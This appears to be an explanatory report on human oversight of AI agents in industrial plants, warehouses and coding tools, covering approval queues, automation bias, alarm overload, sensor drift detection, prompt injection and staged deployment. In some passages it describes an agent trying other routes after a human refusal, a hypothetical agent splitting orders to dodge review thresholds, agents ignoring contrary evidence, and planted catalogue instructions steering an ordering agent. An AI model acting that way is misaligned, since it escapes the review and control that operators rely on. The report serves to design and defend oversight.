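| | Human approval | Human monitoring | Exception handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Each action waits until a person accepts it | The agent acts at once while a person watches | The agent acts alone in routine cases and passes the others to a person |
| What the person sees | One proposed action and the reasons for it | Readings, alarms and actions already taken | Only the cases that a rule or the agent selects |
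| Time available | Until the action would come too late | Until the harm becomes hard to reverse | Until the waiting case becomes urgent |
| What the person can do | Accept, refuse or amend the action | Reverse the action, change a setpoint or hand control to the fallback | Decide the case and change the rule for similar ones |
| Typical failure | The person accepts out of habit | The person notices too late | A harmful case never reaches the person |

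*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to support operators in a power grid control room. When power lines are congested, it offers several plans for relieving them, and the operators keep full control. They can also compare the plans, which they could not do if they were given only one to approve.

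Users of coding agents tend to move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the company's coding agent, Claude Code, run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. This suggests they are still watching, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many problems they missed.

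### What the person needs

Suppose the cooling-plant agent asks to raise the setpoint from 22°C to 23°C while one chiller is under repair. The operator needs five things to oversee it effectively:

- **Information:** The screen shows the chiller's state and the forecast load. These come from the plant's instruments, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as it was in the Korean air-handling study.
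- **Time:** The operator can read all this before the request is out of date.
- **Competence:** The operator knows whether the remaining chillers can carry the afternoon load.
- **Authority:** The operator can refuse without asking a manager or answering for the lost savings.
- **A usable alternative:** The plant runs acceptably after a refusal. If refusing meant setting dozens of valves by hand, most operators would approve.

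Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements for high-risk systems.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measures how much information matters when people judge an AI agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from a simulated office agent. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

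| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

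Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and reading them more than doubled the time volunteers took. Rearranging the facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the group with the log and the group with the rearranged facts each approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

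Unsafe requests are much rarer in practice. If 1 in 100 were unsafe, a reviewer as accurate as the volunteers with the best screen would stop about eight of the ten unsafe requests in every 1,000, but would also refuse about 140 safe ones. Managers would probably press the reviewer to approve more, because about 18 safe requests would be refused for every unsafe one stopped.

### How many requests one person can review

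At 90 seconds a review, one person can assess 40 requests an hour. If a company's ordering agents send 120 requests an hour, the company needs three reviewers, or a threshold that lets some requests through without review. With two reviewers, 40 requests would pile up every hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 320 would be waiting, enough to occupy both reviewers for another four hours.

Even three reviewers would fall behind, because they would have to be busy every second. If requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision for one reviewer:

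average time in minutes = 60 ÷ (40 − requests per hour).

Approval takes an average of 3 minutes at 20 requests an hour, 6 minutes at 30 and 15 minutes at 36. In 15 minutes, the cooling-plant agent would make three more decisions, so an approval should expire if the plant has changed since the request.

Supervising several agents at once creates a similar bottleneck. In RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, Sverker Janson, director of the institute's Center for Applied AI, mentions having seven coding agents open in parallel. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis says that separate text windows don't show what each agent is doing or how its work relates to the others'. Adomaitis also describes an experiment in which agents spent two weeks building a large software product. They got stuck when every step needed full validation, and finished only once they could leave some errors to correct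 later. Postponing corrections is reasonable for draft code that nobody is using yet. The case for skipping reviews is weaker when an action's effects are harder to undo, as they can be once an order is on a lorry or a valve has closed.

### Approval thresholds and what passes unseen

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort requests. Software first blocks actions that a rule forbids, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It judges risk by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, adds novelty, or how much a case differs from those the agent has handled successfully. Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, wants the plant's operations managers to set the thresholds because software suppliers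 and IT departments don't know what a missed warning costs on a particular production line.

Suppose the company applies three rules to its 120 hourly requests.

| Rule, applied in this order | Sent to a person | Still automatic |
|---|---|---|
| The order costs more than 500 euros | 18 | 102 |
| The company cannot cancel it free of charge | 6 | 96 |
| The supplier, the item or the quantity is unusual | 6 | 90 |

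One person can handle the resulting 30 requests in 45 minutes of each hour, and a request gets a decision after 6 minutes on average. The other 90 orders go out without review. At up to 500 euros each, they could cost 45,000 euros an hour, so the company still needs a limit on total spending. An agent could also split an order for 1,200 euros into three of 400, and each would avoid review. Applying the cost rule to the day's total for each supplier would catch this.

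Repeated errors are harder to catch because they look familiar. If someone has entered the shortage cost as 1 euro instead of 9, each order the agent places is cheap, easy to cancel and much like the last. The main damage comes from orders the agent places too late, and reviewers receive no request for an order it hasn't placed. The count of unfilled customer orders would still reveal the problem.

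The company can also check a random sample of the unseen orders. Checking five an hour would take 7.5 minutes of each hour and cover 40 orders in an eight-hour shift. If 2% of the unseen orders were faulty, a reviewer who recognised every fault would have a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55% chance of finding at least one faulty order in a shift, and about an 80% chance over two shifts.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether thresholds improve the decisions left to people. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant.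 The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of requests | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Decided on what the model passed on | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model's sorting passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the excessive actions came back as requests, this group approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. Fewer requests did not lead to more careful decisions in this experiment. The experiment can't show why, and the groups were not fully random because Yan recruited some of the people who set rules separately.

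Approval requests might be more useful if they showed whether the user could recover from the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends this. One interviewee in the study had refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A refusal should therefore also block other routes to the same result, at least until a person lifts the refusal.

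### Automation bias and approval by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Trade articles often claim that this bias makes human approval worthless. Panigrahi writes that operators who must sign off on every reorder start to approve by reflex, and Security Management's *The Authority Gap* calls human reviewers of fast agents a "rubber stamp". Neither article measures how often reviewers miss a harmful request.

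Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse a dangerous command when a coding agent asks for permission to run it. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its agent in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

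The testers added little to the automatic check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their refusals had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its automatic check works, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Users of the real product approve 97% of permission requests, which alone proves little because most commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which is more informative. Plans come up less often than permission requests and involve larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

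The volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* did far better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. But they only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get other work done. An operator who approves setpoints between other duties is in a situation closer to that of the testers.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports don't show how often review fails, because people don't report the times when it works.

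The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Refusing a request should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

There is good evidence that expertise and a real stake reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four, all of which had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the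 AI gave wrong advice on easy examples, the academy group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjustment for age, trust in AI and other differences. Plant engineers may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, but an approval log can't confirm this, because a user can keep approving actions while paying only superficial attention (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). A company could test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmful request that software blocks whatever they answer.

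### Alarm overload

People who monitor a plant rely on alarms, and a single fault can set off dozens. If 30 alarms sound in ten minutes, the operator has 20 seconds for each.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested three levels of support for people running a simulated formaldehyde plant. It had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. One group had no added support. A second had a system that prioritised the important alarms. A third also had the operating procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant that detected the fault early, explained its consequences and listed the steps to take. Each person faced two simpler faults in a storage tank and one that caused a flood of alarms. During the flood, they had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes before a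 colleague in the plant could repair the cooling.

Prioritising alarms reduced errors in the flood but made no significant difference to errors in the simpler faults. With the AI assistant, people reacted and recovered faster in both simpler faults, but their error rate in the flood did not improve significantly.

Each group had only about 22 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the assistant. Amazu and colleagues also compared many measures, so the reduction in errors during the flood (p = 0.034) could be a chance finding. Still, the results suggest that a plant should reduce its alarms before it adds an assistant to explain them, and that it should not judge an assistant only by how well it handles easy faults.

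### Slow takeover

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation does more of the work, people have less to do and routine performance improves, but they understand the situation less well and perform worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that people supervising a system that rarely fails can struggle to find the source of a problem and choose the right response.

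The most precise measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* gives an average of about 2.72 seconds between a car's request to take over and the driver's response. In its own tests, two cars gave average warnings of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane, so a driver who relied on the warning would almost certainly have responded too late. The usual measure of takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines, ends when manual driving starts, but the driver may need longer to regain good control. If a remote supervisor needed 2.72 seconds to respond, a warehouse vehicle moving at 2 metres a second would travel 5.4 metres before it began to brake.

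Plant operators usually have more time, but they also have more to work out. Suppose the server hall is at 24°C when its cooling fails, and it warms by half a degree a minute, reaching its 26°C limit in four minutes. The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm and two to find the cause, and the restored cooling takes three minutes to have an effect. By then the hall is at 24 + 0.5 × 6 = 27°C. To leave enough time, the alarm would have to sound at 26 − 0.5 × 6 = 23°C, only one degree above the normal setpoint, where false alarms would be common. It is safer to let the fallback controller respond first and have the operator look for the cause.

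### Skill loss

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It cites studies that link sustained AI use with weaker skills, less vigilance and poorer recognition of abnormal patterns. It also warns that people who use agents from the start may never learn the skills they would need to correct them. This is a greater problem for a plant than experts losing their skills, because a refresher course can't restore skills an operator never learned.

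If an agent runs a plant 99% of the time, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year gets only 18 hours of practice at controlling it by hand. Many of those hours fall during faults, when the operator has little chance to learn calmly. One eight-hour shift of manual control a month would add 96 hours a year.

### The Amazon retail incidents

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents within a week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out or seeing their account details and prices. According to Amazon, only one incident involved AI tools, and in that one an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

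Internal documents suggest that some managers were more worried about AI. The draft that originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, according to CNBC reporting summarised by Roytburg. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

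On Amazon's account, the tool only gave advice and an engineer decided what to do. The engineer had the authority to reject the advice but apparently lacked the information to see that it was wrong. Another approval step might not have helped, because a second engineer who consulted the same wiki could have made the same mistake. A last-updated date on the page would have given both engineers a reason to check. Amazon also admitted that its systems let the error spread too far, which is a further argument for command limits.

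### When people improve the result

The strongest reply to this evidence is that people know things the agent doesn't and can recognise faults nobody planned for. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 people in a classroom game about ordering stock. Each person played up to three rounds based on real sales data, with the work divided differently in each. The scores below measure profit on a common scale, where higher is better.

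| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| A conventional formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People who decided on each order with the model's help did about 10% better than the model alone. They added most when they noticed something the model had missed, such as a jump in demand or an order that never arrived. Lost orders are a good test of human judgement because the records make the situation look normal. Suppose an agent orders 400 units when the warehouse has 260 left, but the delivery goes missing. At 40 sales a day, the shelf is empty after six and a half days. The agent still counts 400 units on order, which is above its reorder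 level of 260. If customers buy elsewhere instead of waiting, that number never falls and the agent never orders again, but a person who sees the empty shelf would phone the supplier.

Occasional guidance did not produce this benefit. The model scored slightly lower with guidance than alone, although the difference may be due to chance. The benefit also varied between rounds, and in one the model alone did so well that people brought no measurable improvement. Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or better ways to give guidance could narrow the gap between having people decide and having them guide, and models have improved considerably since their experiment.

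The game's players also worked under conditions that few workplaces can match. They managed one product at a time, saw its full history, read the model's reasons and could change the quantity. Anthropic's testers dealt with a stream of commands while doing another job. Reviewing daily orders for 5,000 products at 90 seconds each would take 125 hours a day. A warehouse could instead have a person review only the products with an overdue delivery or a sudden change in sales. Once people have found a fault such as the missing delivery, engineers can write a rule that flags it, which leaves reviewers more time for faults that no rule covers.

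## Faulty sensors, changing plants and tampered data

A rule that flags a missing delivery or an overheating server hall works only if its data are right. If the hall's only temperature sensor reads 2°C low, the agent, its limits and its overseer all depend on the same wrong reading, so every threshold takes effect at 2°C above the intended temperature.

| Check | Reading | True temperature |
|---|---|---|
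| Highest setpoint the safety layer allows | 25°C | 27°C |
| Alarm on the operator's screen | 25.5°C | 27.5°C |
| Point at which the fallback controller takes over | 26°C | 28°C |
| Setpoint the fallback then holds | 22°C | 24°C |

With a setpoint of 25°C, the hall settles at 27°C, a degree above its limit, and every check passes. A validator that simulates the plant would also start from the wrong temperature. The control loop hides the fault too, because the local controller moves the valve until the reading matches the setpoint, so the operator sees a hall exactly on target. A warmer hall also needs less cooling, so the fault looks like an energy saving.

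Vyas and Mercangöz included a fault of this kind in their simulated acetone plant. A sensor reads the reactor's pressure 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3 bar, so a controller that holds the reading at 3 pushes the true pressure towards 4.2, past the 4 bar at which a protective function stops the heating. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped about three hours after the fault began, because of a high liquid level at the base of the distillation column, some distance from the faulty sensor. The simulated protective functions had an advantage over real ones because they used the true pressure instead of a sensor reading.

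### The drifting sensor in a timber dryer

Drying uses more energy than any other sawmill process, and valuable timber is at stake, according to RISE's *Simulate the wood drying process with Torksim or Torksim LC*. In a trial that Elektroniktidningen covered in November 2026, the institute let AI agents monitor a simulated timber dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the tested models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without an alarm sounding.

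The limits restricted what the agents could request, but could not reveal when a request was based on wrong readings. For example, if a sensor reports that dry timber is still wet, requesting more drying is sensible but may crack the timber.

Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. It mentions no comparison with human operators or conventional fault detection, so the trial doesn't show that agents are worse at this than people. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. RISE is therefore working on descriptions that tell an agent what each sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50°C may be normal in a timber dryer but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions should help with absurd readings but may not help much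 with slow drift, which can stay within the plausible range for a long time. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029 and includes trials in real industrial settings, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

Language models may also neglect numbers they do receive. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), models followed users' statements over correct sensor data, and numerical readings had almost no influence on their decisions. Trusting the user can be sensible because real sensors fail, but the paper argues that a model weighing reliability would treat a reading the same way in any format, whereas these models had trouble specifically with numbers.

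Explanations of an agent's decisions can repeat errors in its data. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three language models explained the decisions of an agent that controls electricity generation. The researchers added a false 600 megawatts to the observed demand, and none of the explanations mentioned that the figure might be wrong. One described the extra generation as a routine response to rising demand. However, the false demand was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and the paper recommends running a simple statistical detector on the same data to see whether it can detect the error.

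Agents may also fail to act on contrary evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs and finds 68 in which something the agents had seen contradicted the mistake before its effects showed. The agents acted on it in seven, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. Because the study covers only failures, it doesn't measure how often agents catch such errors. But it is a reason to leave fault detection to ordinary software that can take control away from the agent, instead of adding another number to the agent's input.

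### Several sensors and a vote

The simplest such software compares readings from several sensors that measure the same thing. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. With three, the software can use the median, the middle value. If the hall's sensors read 25.0, 27.0 and 27.1°C, the median is 27.0°C, whereas the average, 26.4°C, still includes part of the error.

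Protective systems often use a two-out-of-three vote, in which the trip acts when at least two sensors pass the limit. One sensor that reads too low can't block the trip, and one that reads too high can't shut the plant down for nothing. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of failing to register a dangerous temperature. If the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

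about a thirtieth of the risk with one sensor.

But failures are rarely independent. The same technician may have calibrated all three sensors against a faulty reference, or all three may sit in the draught from one cooling vent. If 5% of failures affect all three at once, that adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the total rises to about 0.0008. Adding a fourth identical sensor would not reduce the 0.0005 from shared failures.

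A different kind of measurement can help reveal a wrong reading. In guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against alternatives such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, a technician who walks into a hall at 28°C may well notice that the temperature on the screen is wrong.

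### Energy and mass balances

Physical laws link readings that have nothing else in common. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, and in an air-cooled hall the air has to carry it away:

heat removed (kW) ≈ airflow (kg per second) × 1 × temperature rise (°C).

Warming a kilogram of air by one degree takes roughly 1 kilojoule. If the servers draw 400 kilowatts and 40 kilograms of air pass through them each second, the air should warm by 10 degrees. Suppose the air enters at 22°C but the inlet sensor reads 20°C, while the outlet sensor correctly reads 32°C. The apparent rise is 12 degrees, so the air seems to carry off 480 kilowatts, 80 more than the servers use.

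The gap shows that a reading is wrong but not which one, since a faulty airflow meter could also cause it. If both temperature sensors read 2 degrees low, the calculated rise is still correct and the balance does not reveal the error. The balance is also unreliable for some minutes after the load changes, while the equipment itself is warming or cooling. If the meters are accurate only to within 5%, or 20 kilowatts, an error of half a degree is too small to detect.

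A mass balance does the same for materials. In the timber dryer, software could compare the water lost by the timber with the water leaving in the exhaust air. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) gives a supervising language model the alarms and trends, along with mismatches between the measurements and a model of the plant's normal behaviour.

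Engineers don't have to write down every relationship between readings. Vyas and Mercangöz used principal component analysis, a statistical method that learns which readings normally move together. Suppose two readings normally rise and fall by equal amounts, measured in standard deviations from their averages. If one is at +1.5 and the other at −0.5, neither is unusual alone, but together they break the pattern. The closest point that fits the pattern is +0.5 for both. Each reading is 1 away from that point, so the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. The software raises an alert when this error stays above a threshold.

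The monitor watched 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight controllers. The outputs matter because a controller compensating for a fault can keep its own measurement looking normal. In a separate test, the monitor confirmed a pressure sensor fault within a minute. The sensor's reading jumped by 1.2 bar all at once, so the test is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect gradual drift. The diagnosis software also sometimes confused a faulty pressure sensor with a restricted hydrogen vent because the early symptoms were similar.

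### Adding up small differences

Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, is designed for drift. It adds up small deviations that would each pass as noise:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's difference − allowance).

The allowance absorbs normal scatter, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the hall's sensor drifts down by 0.1°C a day, and software compares it daily with a reliable reference sensor. The allowance is 0.2°C and the threshold is 1.

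| Day | Reference minus hall sensor (°C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The alarm sounds on day 6, when the sensor is off by about 0.6 degrees. A simple alarm set to go off at a difference of 1 degree would have sounded around day 10. Lowering the threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

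A constant error of 0.15°C would never trigger this alarm, because it is smaller than the allowance. The method would also miss drift if the reference sensor drifted at the same rate. It needs an independent comparison because the control loop holds the faulty sensor's own reading at the setpoint. If there is no second sensor, software can apply CUSUM to the gap in the energy balance.

### When the plant or the market changes

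Correct readings can also mislead an agent if the plant or the market no longer behaves as it did in training. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the term "model drift" for a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data, and note that changes to a production process can affect the model's performance.

If the warehouse's sales rise from 40 to 60 units a day, it needs 300 units to cover the five days before a delivery arrives. If the stock-ordering agent still reorders at 260 units, the warehouse runs 40 short in every cycle, even though every order complies with the agent's limits.

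Here the company can detect the change quickly, because each day's sales show how wrong the forecast was, and CUSUM can add up the errors. Other predictions take much longer to check. If a model predicts a pump will fail within six months and a crew replaces it as a precaution, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reports that the correct answers needed to detect this kind of decline are often scarce. The industrial research it cites used synthetic or public data and did not study agents.

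A faulty sensor can look just like a change in the plant, because both make the readings stop matching the predictions. Engineers usually respond to a changed plant by retraining the agent on recent data. If the sensor is at fault, retraining teaches the agent to treat the sensor's errors as normal, so engineers should check the sensors first. After a genuine change, they also have to update the fault detector, or it will keep raising alerts about normal operation and operators will learn to ignore it.

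### Stock records that do not match the shelves

A stock record is a mass balance, calculated as old stock plus deliveries minus sales. It leaves out theft, breakage and boxes on the wrong shelf. Suppose the record shows 300 units but the shelf holds 200. A day later, the record reaches 260 and the agent reorders, when only 160 units are left. Those units last four days, but the delivery takes five. The company's reserve of 60 units is too small to cover an error of 100. After the delivery, the record is still 100 too high, so the shortage recurs in every cycle until someone counts the shelf.

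If the records show 300 units but the shelf is empty, the effect is the same as with the missing delivery. Nothing sells, so the recorded stock never falls and the agent never reorders. An agent that learns from sales may also mistake the lack of sales for a lack of demand, so its training data should exclude days when the item was out of stock.

Counting everything daily is too much work, but software can flag items that have unexpectedly stopped selling. If an item sells once a day on average and customers arrive at random, the chance of five days without a sale is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so someone should check the shelf after a gap that long. For an item that sells once every ten days, a gap must last 50 days to be equally unlikely. The check also misses a shelf that has less stock than recorded but isn't empty, because the item keeps selling. Staff therefore still need to count a sample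 of shelves regularly, and to count deliveries before software adds them to the record.

### False data and planted instructions

Unlike an accidental fault, an attacker can choose false data that pass the usual checks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, explains that false sensor readings, logs or documents can steer an agent even if they contain no instructions, because the agent plans from whatever it takes to be true. An attacker can also withhold data, so software should treat a missing reading as a fault and never assume that the last value still holds.

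Language-model agents have an additional weakness, because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text. A sentence in a supplier's catalogue could tell the stock-ordering agent to buy more, and the agent might follow it as if a manager had written it. This is called prompt injection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets out three conditions for preventing such attacks:

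- Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- The data in an agent's commands must come from permitted sources. For example, the bank account for a payment should come from the company's own supplier register and never from an invoice.
- Irrelevant text must not sway the agent's judgement.

The last is the hardest to enforce. In the paper's example, an agent reviews a research paper that describes itself as the best in its field, and the praise makes the review more favourable. There is no instruction for a filter to remove. Developers can test for this by comparing the agent's reviews with and without the praise, but only for the kinds of text they think of. The ordering agent could avoid some of the problem if separate software passed it only a catalogue's prices, quantities and delivery dates, though those figures could still be false.

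*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, checks text and sensor readings separately. One check estimates a repair's urgency from the readings and compares it with the urgency the agent chose. If a tampered document makes the agent play down a fault, the two urgency levels should differ. False readings would mislead this check too, so a second check examines the readings first and, if it can't reach a reliable judgement, passes the case to a person before the language model runs. The argument that the two checks complement each other assumes that an attacker changes either the text or the readings, but not both, and can't alter the monitor itself.

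### Separated networks and authenticated commands

Companies can also make it harder for an attacker to reach the data and the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models typically work at the business levels of the Purdue model, possibly on data exported from the plant's network. A data diode, which is a one-way device, lets such data out but has no physical path back in, so an attacker who took over the business software could not use that connection to send commands to the plant. The agencies warn that a central store of operating data can help attackers plan a more targeted attack, so the exported data still need protection.

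A one-way connection suits an agent that only gives advice. The cooling-plant agent has to send setpoints back, so it needs a separate network whose only route to the controllers runs through the safety layer. Office computers and the software that reads suppliers' documents stay outside that network. Neither arrangement corrects false readings before they reach the agent.

Authentication protects commands between the safety layer and the controller. The safety layer attaches a code to each command, calculated from the command and a secret key. The controller checks the code and refuses any command that someone without the key has sent or altered. Each command also includes a number that increases every time, so the controller can refuse an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

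The code shows where a command came from, but not whether it is sensible. If a planted sentence leads the agent to request 25°C, the safety layer authenticates that request like any other within its limits. Sensors can authenticate their readings in the same way, but a badly calibrated sensor will still send an authenticated reading that is 2 degrees too low.

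## Testing an agent before widening its authority

An authenticated agent can issue a command that is based on correct readings and stays within every limit but is still a poor decision. A company has to test the agent to find out how often this happens, so companies tend to extend an agent's authority in stages, as Google did when it moved its cooling system from advice to direct control.

### Six stages

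The table shows a typical sequence of stages, the evidence that justifies advancing the agent, and the result that justifies moving it back.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Result that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs a simulated plant or warehouse | It beats the existing method in normal, busy and faulty conditions, and its worst runs are tolerable | An intolerable run, after which engineers change the agent and start again |
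| Running beside the live system | Reads live data and logs what it would do | Its proposals respect the limits and would have cost no more than the actual decisions | Live data lead to mistakes that the simulation never showed |
| Advice | Shows proposals to staff, who act themselves | Staff get better results with it, and their rejections reveal no recurring mistake | Following the advice makes results worse |
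| Approved actions | Carries out a proposal once a person accepts it | Commands have the predicted effect, and reviewers catch deliberately planted errors | Staff have to undo an approved action, or reviewers miss planted errors |
| Action within narrow limits | Acts alone on cheap, reversible decisions | Enough trials to rule out an unacceptable failure rate, and a successful handover to the fallback | A harmful action, or an unexplained rise in refused commands |
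| Wider limits | Acts alone on more items or in larger steps | The same evidence again for each extension | The same results as under narrow limits |

In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford of the automation company Honeywell recommends testing agents in digital twins and training simulators before they get any authority in production. Ford would then let an agent update a logbook on its own but require a person to authorise changes to a critical process. Setting the thresholds for passing a stage before it begins helps, because a team that has spent months on an agent may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

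Running an agent beside the live system can give misleading totals. Suppose the stock-ordering agent proposes ordering 400 units on Monday, but the human buyer waits until Wednesday to order. On Tuesday the agent sees that nothing is on order and proposes 400 again. Its proposals now total 800 units, although it would have ordered only 400 if it had been in charge. For a fair comparison, engineers have to replay the recorded sales in a simulation where the agent's own orders arrive.

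The comparison should also cover how the agent responds to a problem, because recognising it isn't enough. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four language models ran a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks in each of 50 scenarios. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly data. Each identified 84% to 88% of the problems, typically within a week.

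Their costs differed far more. Deb and Krishnan's score is 0 for a simple reorder rule that ignores all the warning signs, and 1 for a statistical program that receives the same data as the models plus the exact probabilities used in the simulation. The models scored between 0.62 and −0.23. If the simple rule cost $10,000 and the program $6,000, those scores would mean costs of $7,520 and $10,920. Two of the four models did worse than the simple rule but named problems slightly faster than the other two, so a manager who read only the diagnoses would have given these two more authority. Their records suggest that they overspent on protection, such as air freight.

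### The Beer Game

The most detailed evidence on how much an ordering agent's results vary comes from the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players can't talk to one another. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case owed to a customer. The players try to minimize the chain's total cost.

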